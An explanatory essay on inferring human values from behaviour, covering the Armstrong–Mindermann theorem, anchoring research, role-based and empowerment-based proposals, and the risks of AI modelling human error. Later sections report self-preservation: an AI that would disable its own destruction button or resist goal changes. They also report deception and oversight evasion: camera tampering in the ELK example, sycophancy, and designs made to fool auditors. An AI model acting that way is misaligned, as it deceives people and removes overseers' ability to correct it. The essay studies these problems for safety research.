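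In a comment on that essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone's values stay the same when she switches from acting to judging, but some of her biases don't, so any difference between what she does and what she approves of should come from bias. The smoker lights up but approves of quitting, which suggests that bias affects either the smoking or the approval. Martin hopes this comparison would reduce the number of assumptions an AI needs, but accepts that it would still need some. In particular, the AI would have to assume that approval is usually less biased than action. That seems right for the smoker, but less so for a man who disapproves of his own homosexuality because of how his parents raised him.

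### How people manage to read one another

People separate values from mistakes with little effort. If a woman buys nicotine patches, throws them away and cries about it, nearly everyone will agree that she is struggling to quit smoking. Yet the theorem applies to human observers as much as to AI systems.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong notes that people often agree that someone is angry, or that drink impairs judgement. He concludes that learning values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". On this view, an AI could extract the assumptions that people already use, so nobody has to work out the right ones from first principles.

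A reader of that essay asked why this should be any easier. The methods people use to infer one another's values show up only in their behaviour, so they are as hard to identify as the values themselves. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but he thought it was possible and would be more useful than learning one person's values, because an AI that learned how people infer values could apply the method to anyone.

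How hard it would be to extract people's preferences depends on how their minds are organised, and Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a designer labels a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The AI generalises from them well enough to understand what psychologists and novelists mean by a preference, and can then learn the rest from books. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very similar to a matter of taste and has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. The AI would classify the labelled examples correctly but make serious mistakes on new cases.

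Language models are some evidence for the optimistic view. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged what people liked much as human observers did, although nobody had given it a list of biases. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because GPT-4o had learned to predict what people say about one another's values, and speech is behaviour. A designer who used those predictions to decide what the smoker wants would be adding the normative assumption that people want what others generally judge them to want.

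That assumption isn't always true, since observers tend to overestimate how rational other people are. It also works best where people agree. Most observers would agree about the woman crying over her patches, but fewer would agree about a man of eighty who has smoked all his life and says he doesn't intend to stop.

### Attempts to state the missing assumptions

One proposal, from a reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, is to infer values from how people learn. The reader imagines a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, he eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, he reliably picks the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes that people's choices improve with practice can infer that he prefers the cupcake, without assuming that he was rational at the start. This modest assumption works well for the toddler but fails for the smoker.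 She too may have coughed and felt sick at first, and after a thousand cigarettes she smokes more reliably, so the observer would wrongly infer that she prefers to smoke.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, has proposed a more general test, which assumes that people are much better at getting what they want than someone who acts at random. Under this test, a reward function is more plausible if it is simple and if a random policy would rarely score as high on it as the person does. Suppose the smoker makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a day, where 15 are ordinary decisions that she makes well and 5 are about cigarettes. If she wants to smoke, she gets all 20 right, and someone tossing a coin would do as well about once in a million days. If she wants to quit, she gets 15 right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one day in 48. If she wants the reverse of everything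 she does, she gets none right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well every day.

So the test rejects the mirror image, which simplicity alone could not do. But if the other two reward functions are equally simple, the test also favours the explanation that the smoker wants to smoke over the one that they want to quit, by a factor of 21,700. Other behaviour, such as buying nicotine patches, might reduce that factor. Still, any test that favours explanations in which people get what they want will tend to count a frequent, well-organised habit as something they value.

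Armstrong's own research agenda, published in June 2019, starts from a person's thoughts instead of her actions. In his discussion with readers of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he explains that people often imagine real or hypothetical situations and judge some outcomes better or worse than others. He treats each judgement as a small piece of a preference. The smoker may imagine a cigarette after dinner and judge it good, then imagine herself at seventy, out of breath on the stairs, and judge that bad. She may also wish that she didn't want cigarettes, which is a preference about her preferences. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the agenda sorts these pieces by level and combines them from the top down into a single utility function, with the preferences about preferences affecting how the rest are combined.

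This is more promising for the smoker than the tests based on her choices, because her wish to be rid of the craving counts directly. It also avoids the theorem, since two people who behave identically can imagine different things. But it depends on finding these judgements in a brain. The same reader predicted that most neuroscientists would say their methods weren't good enough, and wouldn't be within ten years. Armstrong conceded that this use of neuroscience was still close to science fiction. The reader also pointed out that people model one another. If the smoker imagines how much her brother would enjoy a cigarette, her brain contains a judgement that cigarettes are good, and an AI would need a rule for recognising that the judgement isn't hers.

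The agenda also has to specify how much each preference counts. If the wish to quit outweighs ten thousand small cravings, it does so because Armstrong's method gives preferences about preferences a special role. Many people would endorse this, but someone who thought the wish was only fear of her doctor's disapproval would want to give it less weight, and scanning her brain more carefully might not change their mind.

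Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human feedback as well as to demonstrations, because giving a rating is also a kind of behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites their result as a difficulty for inferring rewards from demonstrations, and presents human feedback as a way of learning what people want without them. But anyone who designs a system that learns from feedback has to assume a model of how people's preferences arise from their reward functions, whether or not they state it, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) points out.

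Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran studies to see whether they could influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better, rather than looking for a model that fits people. If this succeeds, the designer knows more about the planner because she helped to shape it. This is practical for evaluators, who can learn a way of answering as part of their job, but it can't be applied to past behaviour, such as a smoker's last twenty years of smoking. It also has to assume that learning to answer differently changes only how evaluators express their preferences, not what they prefer, because their answers would be the same in either case.

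## Whether people are agents with values to be found

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with there being a fact about what the smoker wants that her behaviour does not reveal. A more radical possibility is that no such fact exists. In that case, even someone who knew everything she would ever do and the position of every atom in her brain could describe her as wanting to smoke or as wanting to quit, and neither description would be the only correct one.

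A cloud contains a definite amount of water, though it is hard to measure. Better instruments would help with that, but they would never locate the cloud's edge, because the droplets thin out gradually and the edge depends on how thin a mist still counts as cloud. Value learning needs better evidence if values are like the amount of water, but if they are like the edge, somebody has to decide where to draw it.

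### What a thermostat wants

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on value learning, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no single set of true values for an AI to match. He makes the case most simply in another essay, using a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever the temperature falls below its setting. While the vents that carry warm air upstairs are open, the thermostat seems to want the whole house to be at 20°C. If someone blocks those vents, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and it then acts as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at 20°C.

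Steiner argues that neither of these is what the thermostat really wants. An observer could find a description that covers both cases, such as "it wants to raise its output when the input voltage is below the level set by the dial". But that is close to a description of the wiring, and the word "wants" no longer adds anything. As the observer extends the description to cover more environments, it becomes more mechanical and less like a description of an agent.

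Steiner thinks the same is true of people. If he lived among his distant ancestors, he would eat fruit and vegetables, and an observer would say that he wanted them. Once Doritos were available, he would eat those instead, so the observer would have to say that he wanted things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would act as if he wanted more heroin, and the observer would predict his behaviour better with anatomy and chemistry than with any account of his tastes. Steiner thinks the first description failed because it only worked in a certain range of environments, not because Doritos satisfy his true values better than berries do.

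Steiner calls the idea that the thermostat wants something an "intentional stance" model, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she expects it to protect its queen, since in practice she couldn't predict its moves by tracing the currents in its chips. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being something that this strategy predicts well. He accepted that two interpretations of a person might predict her equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

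Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* also discusses a thermostat, but in a way that makes people look less like one. The same device could control the water in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, so very little ties its "desire" to temperature. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit it. A woman who finds her bedroom cold and the vent covered will uncover the vent, fetch a heater or complain to her landlord. If she acts at all sensibly, this rules out the interpretation that she cared only about the temperature downstairs. The thermostat comparison therefore makes Steiner's argument look stronger than it is. People's behaviour greatly narrows the possible descriptions of their values, though in cases like heroin it may still leave several.

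### Whether people who build models must want things

One reader objected that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, and is an agent at least in that respect. The reader also doubted that a model of people as complicated thermostats would predict that someone would write an essay comparing people to thermostats. A model that could explain why people model each other would have to treat some people as wanting things.

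Steiner replied that a simulation of every particle in a person would predict the essay without mentioning wants, and that a psychological model might too, if it replaced wants with several parts that sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes conflict. The reader answered that such models need far more computation. A spectator who is poor at chess can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, but she can predict that he will beat a randomly chosen opponent because she knows that he wants to win and is good at it. She would have to be as good at chess as he is to make the same prediction from a purely mechanical model of him.

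This is a good argument that people need the idea of wanting, but Steiner doesn't dispute that. He agrees that people want things in the everyday sense, meaning that such descriptions are useful, but denies that one of them is privileged. The reader also asked what Steiner could mean by calling it "bad" to build an AI that treats people as agents, if not that the AI would fail to give people what they want. Steiner replied that he did mean what he wants, according to how he happens to be modelling himself at the time. He has several such models, all of them vague and fallible. He compares them to train lines that share a track and later diverge, at which point it doesn't help a passenger to ask which line she had really wanted all along.

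By the end, the reader accepted that nobody could infer a single true want from a person's physical state without much more work in psychology and philosophy. But the reader thought some difficulties were manageable. For example, if wants change over time, the AI can go by what a person wants now. The most serious difficulty was that each description of a person's wants only works in a limited range of situations.

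To get around this, a reader of Steiner's later series suggested that people could have one set of preferences for each environment, plus preferences about which environment to live in. Someone might want apples in the Stone Age and Doritos today, and an AI would only need to know which environment they were in. Steiner replied that people don't have a coherent set of preferences even within one environment. Another reader objected, more tellingly, that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer. An AI might struggle to decide which of a woman's conflicting statements to believe, even if one account of her values was the best. To support his stronger claim, Steiner would need evidence that some preferences don't exist until something prompts them.

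### Preferences that people form when asked

Psychologists have collected such evidence since the 1970s. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the riskier one gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Both carried a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. An AI would conclude that these people preferred the safer gamble if it learned from their choices, but the riskier one if it learned from their prices.

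Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec ran the social security number experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, and published it in 2003 as *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*. They showed 55 students six products and asked each to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then gave the most they would pay. They might have to buy a product, so they had a reason to answer carefully. The table compares the average answers of the 20% of students with the lowest digits and the 20% with the highest.

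| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $9 | $26 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| Ordinary wine | $9 | $28 |
| Highly rated wine | $12 | $38 |

A designer who wants to correct for the digits as a bias needs to know what a student would pay without any anchor, and there may be no such amount. If the experimenters hadn't supplied a number, the student might have started from an advertisement or the price of her last keyboard. So the keyboard may have no definite value to her until someone asks what she would pay.

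The table also shows a stable ordering, since both groups valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, as did nearly all the students individually. They seem to have brought this ordering to the experiment and made up the scale there. So the result supports neither the view that preferences all exist beforehand nor the view that people invent them from nothing.

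Generalising from students pricing unfamiliar gadgets to everything people care about would also be a mistake. Seeing an arbitrary number would not make a mother indifferent to whether her child is run over. Even for consumer goods, the effect may be smaller than it first seemed, since Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring in similar experiments in 2012. How far people construct their preferences probably varies a lot, and an AI would need to know whether an answer reflects an existing preference or one the question helped to create.

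### Learning how people want to be understood

Steiner's own response is to let people's views about how an AI should interpret them guide its interpretation. His series starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure tends to make it a worse guide to what people wanted it to measure. For example, if trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they collect, the dolphins may learn to tear it into smaller pieces. In the usual picture of value learning, the AI's estimate of someone's values is the measure and their true values are the target, so optimising the estimate may turn any small gap between the two into a disaster.

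Steiner thinks this picture works for dolphins, because the trainers wanted a clean pool and were wrong about what the reward would produce. He thinks it misleads people about harder cases, where there is no single correct answer about what people want. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in his series, compares different reasonable accounts of a person's values with each other rather than with a correct answer. These accounts mostly agree in ordinary life and disagree in strange circumstances. An AI can then go wrong by interpreting people in ways they would object to, or by settling disagreements between the accounts in ways they would dislike. It can also push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

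Under this approach, the smoker could tell the AI to treat her cravings as something that happens to her and her resolutions as her own. Steiner calls such wishes meta-preferences. He thinks they need no deeper justification, because no further fact about her could prove them right or wrong. But they create a circle, because the AI has to interpret the smoker to learn how she wants to be interpreted. If it began by trusting what she says outside the bar on Friday nights, it might learn that she wants it to respect her cravings. Steiner finds the circularity acceptable. That seems right if different sensible starting points lead to the same conclusion, but he hasn't shown that they do.

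He also wants the AI to be cautious about creating situations so unfamiliar that the accounts of people's values diverge. One reader replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technology. Caution may stop an AI from seeking out the strangest situations, but it can't prevent all unfamiliar ones.

This response needs a more elaborate model of humans than ordinary IRL. The AI would have to search a detailed model of the world for descriptions that treat people as agents, compare preferences stated in different concepts, and use people's views about interpretation to change how it learns. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists all of these as unsolved problems.

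### Reasons and roles in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct their preferences, and ask what people construct them from. A preference only ranks one option above another. Without the reasons for that ranking, an AI has little idea how the person would judge something new. Those reasons draw on richer ideas such as health, beauty and honesty, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

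They propose a three-stage model of decisions, called Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a democratic country where she is at severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She first judges each country separately on freedom and on security, then tries to weigh freedom against security, and then acts on the result. The weighing may fail, leaving what the philosophers call a preferential gap, in which she prefers neither country but doesn't value them equally either.

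If the countries were exactly tied for her, a slightly higher salary in one of them would settle the question, but if there is a gap, it probably won't. An AI can represent the gap by giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. For example, the democratic country might be worth between 3 and 8 to her and the secure one between 4 and 7. Raising the secure country's range by 0.5 leaves the two overlapping, so she still can't choose. The Boltzmann formula can't represent a gap, so an AI that used it and saw such people split evenly between the countries would infer a tie, and might advise her to move for a small pay rise.

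Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a broadly useful AI, because they change over time and with context. They would have the AI follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Pharmacists already work this way. A pharmacist who sells the smoker nicotine patches has to give accurate advice, respect her decision and keep it private, but he doesn't need a complete theory of what she wants from life. An AI assistant can influence people's preferences by how it asks about them, so it might also need a rule against mentioning a price first.

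An AI that follows standards for a role needs to know less about a person, but it still needs a human model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an AI has to estimate a person's goals to judge whether an action would help them. If the smoker asks an assistant to get her through a difficult evening, the assistant has to work out whether she wants a distraction or directions to a shop that sells cigarettes. For this, they recommend models based on resource rationality, combined with what language models have learned about evaluative words.

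They suggest that assuming resource rationality may avoid the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found. The assumption does make the anti-rational smoker implausible, since nobody would use scarce mental effort to reliably pick the worst option. It helps less in deciding whether her craving is a taste or a mistake. The standards may not settle that either, because an assistant has to know which of her decisions to respect.

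### Inferring one value from another

People can often tell what a stranger values without having seen him choose anything. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. De Font-Reaulx assumes that the cousin values his health and thinks a scorpion would threaten it. Few people ever make choices that show what they think of scorpions, let alone of catastrophes that have never happened, so an AI that learned only from behaviour would miss most of what they care about.

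De Font-Reaulx argues that values have a rational structure that fills these gaps. People value many things because they expect them to bring about other things they value. He expresses the value of an outcome o as:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact is the difference she thinks o makes to the expected value of each further outcome x.

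His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose, for illustration, that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes her risk is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The expected value is −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so getting vaccinated is worth 6 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she learned she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

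An AI could also reason in the other direction. If it learned that the vaccine was worth 6 to Miriam and knew she believed it cut her risk of flu by 6 percentage points, it could divide 6 by 0.06 and infer that the flu is worth −100 to her. An AI using ordinary IRL might conclude only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no reason to infer that she would like a flu-free office, and it might keep booking appointments for her after she became immune.

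The method therefore requires a model of people's beliefs that includes what they think causes what. If Miriam believed that the vaccine cut her risk only from 10% to 9%, the same value of 6 would imply that the flu was worth −600 to her. An AI that was wrong about her beliefs would carry the error into everything it inferred from that figure.

De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, and cites neuroscience research suggesting that brains compute expected value in something like a common currency. This challenges Steiner's view, because a structure that people use to make decisions is more than a convenient fiction. But De Font-Reaulx defines someone's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it, and the anchoring experiment shows that this judgement can depend on how she encounters it. A student might judge the same keyboard to be worth $16 or $56,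 depending on the anchor. The structure explains the stable part of her judgements, such as preferring the better wine, more easily than it explains the dollar amounts.

Every sensible description of a person also gives the same answer in his examples. A scorpion in the bedroom threatens health, comfort and sleep, so it hardly matters which of these is basic. Smoking is a harder case, because a cigarette relieves a craving but damages health. Before an AI can add the two together, it has to decide whether the smoker values the relief or is only motivated by it. De Font-Reaulx raises the simpler case of someone who smokes because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. He leaves open whether an AI should help that man get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the truth.

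### Leaving the goals open

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It tries to protect and increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. To measure one person's power, it considers a wide range of possible goals, estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she had it, and combines the answers:

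power = log₂ Σ (capability for each goal)^ζ

Capability is roughly the probability that she would achieve the goal, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so the formula gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If each of her two options were instead a coin toss between two outcomes, giving her a 50% chance of achieving any one of four goals, her power would be log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

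Suppose we count only two goals, smoking and quitting, and ignore delay. The AI thinks that the smoker would certainly manage to go on smoking if she wanted to, but would have only a 10% chance of quitting if she wanted that. The sum of the squared chances is 1 + 0.01, which gives her almost no power. A treatment that raised her chance of quitting to 50% without making it harder to smoke would bring the sum to 1.25, so the AI would have a reason to offer it without deciding whether she wanted to quit. Hiding her cigarettes, so that she was certain to quit if she wanted to but had only a 10% chance of going on smoking if she wanted that, would leave the sum at 1.01.

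This appealing result depends on the treatment not reducing her chance of achieving the other goal. If it cut her chance of going on smoking to 80%, the sum would fall to 0.89 and the AI would have a reason not to offer it. Heitzig and Potham build in this effect deliberately, through a rule that shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one increases a person's power. For someone struggling against a habit, the easier goal may well be to continue it.

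The result also depends on the list of goals. If it contained twelve brands of cigarette and a single entry for quitting, the formula would mostly measure her freedom to choose between brands. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest deriving the goals from the possible states of the world. That removes one arbitrary choice, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide those states.

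The approach doesn't need a reward function for the smoker, but it does need a planner, a model of what she would do if she had each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham give an example that mixes habit with limited planning:

behaviour = ν × habit + (1 − ν) × Boltzmann choice

Here ν (nu) is the probability that she acts from habit. The rest of the time she follows the Boltzmann formula, and β can vary with the situation if necessary. The model also includes what she expects other people to do, so that it can account for social norms.

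Because the AI expects people to make mistakes, it won't always give them more options. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best menu size when each item achieves a different goal and the person follows the Boltzmann formula. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best size is about six items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the intended one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
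| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

The same expectation leads the AI to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and prefers to get things done slightly sooner. The AI does best by asking her once whether she meant the command before acting.

Some other consequences are less welcome. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI will usually let people pause it but will probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would have less power if they lost its help permanently. It might also mislead people about what others will do, if the false belief helped them cooperate. These are mathematical results and conjectures about simple situations. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger environments and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

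The human model is a likely source of error. If the AI wrongly assumed that the smoker could quit whenever she chose, it would credit her with a full bit of power and see no need for treatment. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. Observing more smokers won't necessarily correct the model. To learn how people behave when they are trying to quit, the AI has to know which of them are trying, so modelling the planner involves the same ambiguity between values and mistakes.

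The model also has aims other than realism. In an earlier version, described in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had the AI assume that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They explain that this assumption is "not for realism" but to encourage the AI to make commitments, because if it believes people are wary, it will expect them to plan better once it has promised how it will behave. An AI with this model would misjudge people who already trusted it.

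Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise in which the AI starts out not knowing people's goals and learns about them with Bayes' rule, giving more likely goals more weight in the formula. An AI that learned slowly would go on protecting the smoker's ability both to smoke and to quit, but one that learned quickly from her daily habit might soon give nearly all the weight to smoking and stop offering her help to quit.

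## What an AI can do with a model of human error

An AI that has learned that the smoker lights up after arguments could suggest a walk as soon as an argument ends. A tobacco company could use the same knowledge to decide when to send her a discount. A model of where people's judgement fails can help an AI correct for the failures, but it can also help an AI win their approval, attention or money without giving them anything they value.

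A model of what evaluators believe carries the same risk. An AI that knows which camera angle makes a robot hand seem to be holding a ball can discount ratings made from that angle. But if its goal is to get high ratings, it can use the same knowledge to position the hand so that it only appears to hold the ball.

### A recommender that knows its user's weaknesses

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 new videos each day and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Each video has a score between 0 and 1 for each of ten features. Five, such as genre and storyline, relate to what people enjoy. The other five, such as cliffhangers, are tricks that keep people watching whether or not they enjoy the video. The user has ten matching numbers, five for her tastes and five for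 her susceptibility to the tricks.

P(watches to the end) = exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

ΔR is the distance between the user's tastes and the video's first five scores, and Δp is the same for the tricks. A close match on either makes her more likely to finish the video, but only a match with her tastes gives her anything of value. Gorman and Armstrong set that value at 10 − 100ΔR², where 0 is what she would get from doing something else. Suppose one day's selection includes these two videos:

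| Video | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance she finishes it | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her tastes, but its tricks don't work on her | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% | 5 |
| Suits her tastes less well, but its tricks work | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A system that earns points only for finished videos would recommend the second.

Gorman and Armstrong compared four versions of this system with one that always picked the video closest to the user's tastes. They averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

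| What the system knew at the start | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | A loss, between the next two at first |
| Her tastes | Between the first and fourth versions | The smallest loss at first, then growing |
| Her weaknesses | The same as for tastes | The largest loss at first, then shrinking |
| Both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Both, but aiming to suit her tastes | About 46% | About 3 |

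Knowing the user's tastes and knowing her weaknesses were equally useful for getting her to finish videos, because the formula treats them alike. But what she got out of the videos differed, because a system that knows only what someone likes has to offer her something she likes, while one that knows only her weaknesses can only exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes an AI more dangerous than knowing their values does, however powerful the AI is. They recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases and using them to deduce values from behaviour.

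The simulation supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Falling for a trick is worth nothing to the user by definition, so a system that started with information only about the tricks would inevitably serve her worse. The system that started with information only about her tastes lost its advantage as it learned her weaknesses from which videos she finished, and the value she got fell towards −2.4. The last two systems in the table had the same information about her, but the value she got was −2.4 with one and 3 with the other, entirely because the systems had different objectives.

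A further simulation suggests that an AI could quickly learn a person's weaknesses. The basic system has a timeline of each video's features and a record of how long the user watched, but it uses only the average features and whether she finished. A person with the same data might notice which moments made her stop. To imitate this, Gorman and Armstrong built a version that learned one of the user's ten numbers, picked at random, each time she rejected a video. It began as badly as the uninformed system but soon did almost as well as the fully informed one. A company could therefore store apparently harmless viewing records for years, then use a better algorithm to infer its users' weaknesses in detail.

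### Whether an AI can learn values without learning errors

The advice to learn values directly is hard to follow because, as Armstrong himself had helped to prove, an AI can't conclude anything about a person's values from her behaviour without some assumption about her errors. So learning values "directly" has to mean learning them from something other than behaviour.

Gorman and Armstrong suggest giving the AI normative assumptions, for example that moral values matter more than tastes, or that it should disregard a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. But an AI can't disregard a prejudice unless it can recognise it, so the second assumption already requires a model of error.

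Even if developers could tell an AI what someone values, the AI could still work out her errors by watching her. In the crisps example, an AI that knew how much the owner preferred the small bag could work out from his choices how strongly habit pulled him towards the large one. It could then exploit that habit to sell him other things in large bags.

Only the advice about timing still holds. Developers will probably get some normative assumptions wrong at first and correct them after seeing what the AI does. Until they finish, the AI is pursuing something other than what people want. Gorman and Armstrong worry that an AI that can already predict people well might use that ability to stop its developers from changing its goals. They therefore want an AI to know most or all of people's preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions. This argument is more persuasive than the video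 recommender argument because it applies even to developers who mean well.

But keeping an AI ignorant of people's errors also limits how well it can help them. An assistant that knew the smoker wanted to quit, but knew nothing about cravings, would see no reason for concern when she said she was buying one last packet. A designer could instead let the AI model her errors, and base its reward on an estimate of her values that corrects for them, rather than on her approval. This removes the incentive to exploit the errors the model includes, but the AI could still gain reward by exploiting any it leaves out.

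### Telling people what they would believe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has described how a model of human error could arise without anyone intending it. In an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI predicts what cameras will show and looks for plans whose results will look good on camera. Some of those plans might tamper with the cameras. The footage would then look fine to a person, while the AI's internal calculations could represent what really happened.

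The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond on a pedestal. A thief takes it and hacks the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. People would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is gone. Developers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal calculations. They would reward it for agreeing with them in cases where they were confident of the answer.

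At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into terms people understand, so it would report that the diamond is gone. A human simulator works out what the camera shows, then gives the answer a person would reach from the footage, so it would report that the diamond is still there.

When the trainers' answers are all correct, both reporters agree with them every time. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the training then gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity in behaviour, but here it concerns what the AI will report about the world. When the trainers make a mistake, the human simulator does better, because it makes the same mistake. It would also be excellent by the standards used to judge predictors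 of people.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for training a direct translator. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but for each main approach, its researchers could still describe a case in which it might fail. One approach was to look for signs of a human model inside the reporter. If the reporter works by simulating a person, another program should be able to reuse parts of it to predict what people will do. ARC's researchers replied that training might produce a scrambled simulator that no other program could use.

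Another proposal penalised sudden changes of answer. For example, a thief might raise a false picture in front of the camera in a series of thefts, taking a second the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until at the tenth theft the picture goes up between two frames. A direct translator would treat the ninth and tenth thefts alike, but a human simulator would switch from saying that the diamond was gone to saying that it was safe. However, it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly changes what that state means.

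These counterexamples only have to be possible, because ARC wants methods that work in the worst case. They don't show that any existing system is a human simulator. However, *Observation Interference* (2024) cites experiments on a related problem, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as showing that optimising language models for human feedback teaches them to mislead people.

A familiar form of this is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with users or flatters them because they reward it. A sycophantic chatbot could adapt to each user, like a human simulator with a separate model for every questioner. It would tell the man who thinks seatbelts are dangerous that he is right, and tell his doctor the opposite. But a chatbot can also mislead people through an error that most of them share, as the robot hand did. So evidence that training makes a model misleading doesn't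 show that the model has learned the weaknesses of particular people without further tests.

### Building some systems without human models

One response is to leave out the model of people that makes all this possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that researchers should put more effort into safe designs for highly capable AI that don't rely on modelling people. They thought that nearly all practical safety work assumed such models and that the alternative deserved a proper attempt, but they did not propose abandoning human models altogether.

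Their main argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transport network, half of the AI's designs are good, and human auditors approve every good design and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 83% chance of being good. But if the AI has a model of the auditors and has learned to make bad designs look convincing, 90% of the bad ones might pass, and an approved design would have only a 53% chance of being good. Approval is then weaker evidence, even though the auditors are just as careful, because the AI's designs depend partly on what auditors approve of.

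Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A high mark is good evidence that a student knows the subject if she studied it, and weaker evidence if she studied past exam papers. They admit that some of the problem remains without a human model. Developers who see a flawed design will adjust the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may get a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker, since it acts only when the developers step in.

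They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If someone accidentally reverses a sign, an AI for solving puzzles will solve them badly, but an AI with a detailed model of what people value might pursue the opposite of what they value. An AI that accurately represents and cares about people's values also gives criminals something to threaten. And a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

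The case against avoiding human models is partly that an AI without them may be less useful, and Kumar and Garrabrant make much of this case themselves. A transport network is for people, so it is hard even to state the task of designing one without describing them. Tasks that seem unrelated to people, such as puzzles, still carry information about whoever designed them. An AI that could only prove theorems would avoid many of these problems, but it isn't obvious how its owners would use theorems to bring about a better future.

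An AI can also learn about people from their supervision. It may learn little if they judge only its results and can check those against a measurement or a proof. Judging how it reasons as well could catch dangerous plans earlier, but that feedback contains much more information about what people notice and approve of. Removing the AI's model of humans may therefore mean giving up some of the supervision meant to keep it safe.

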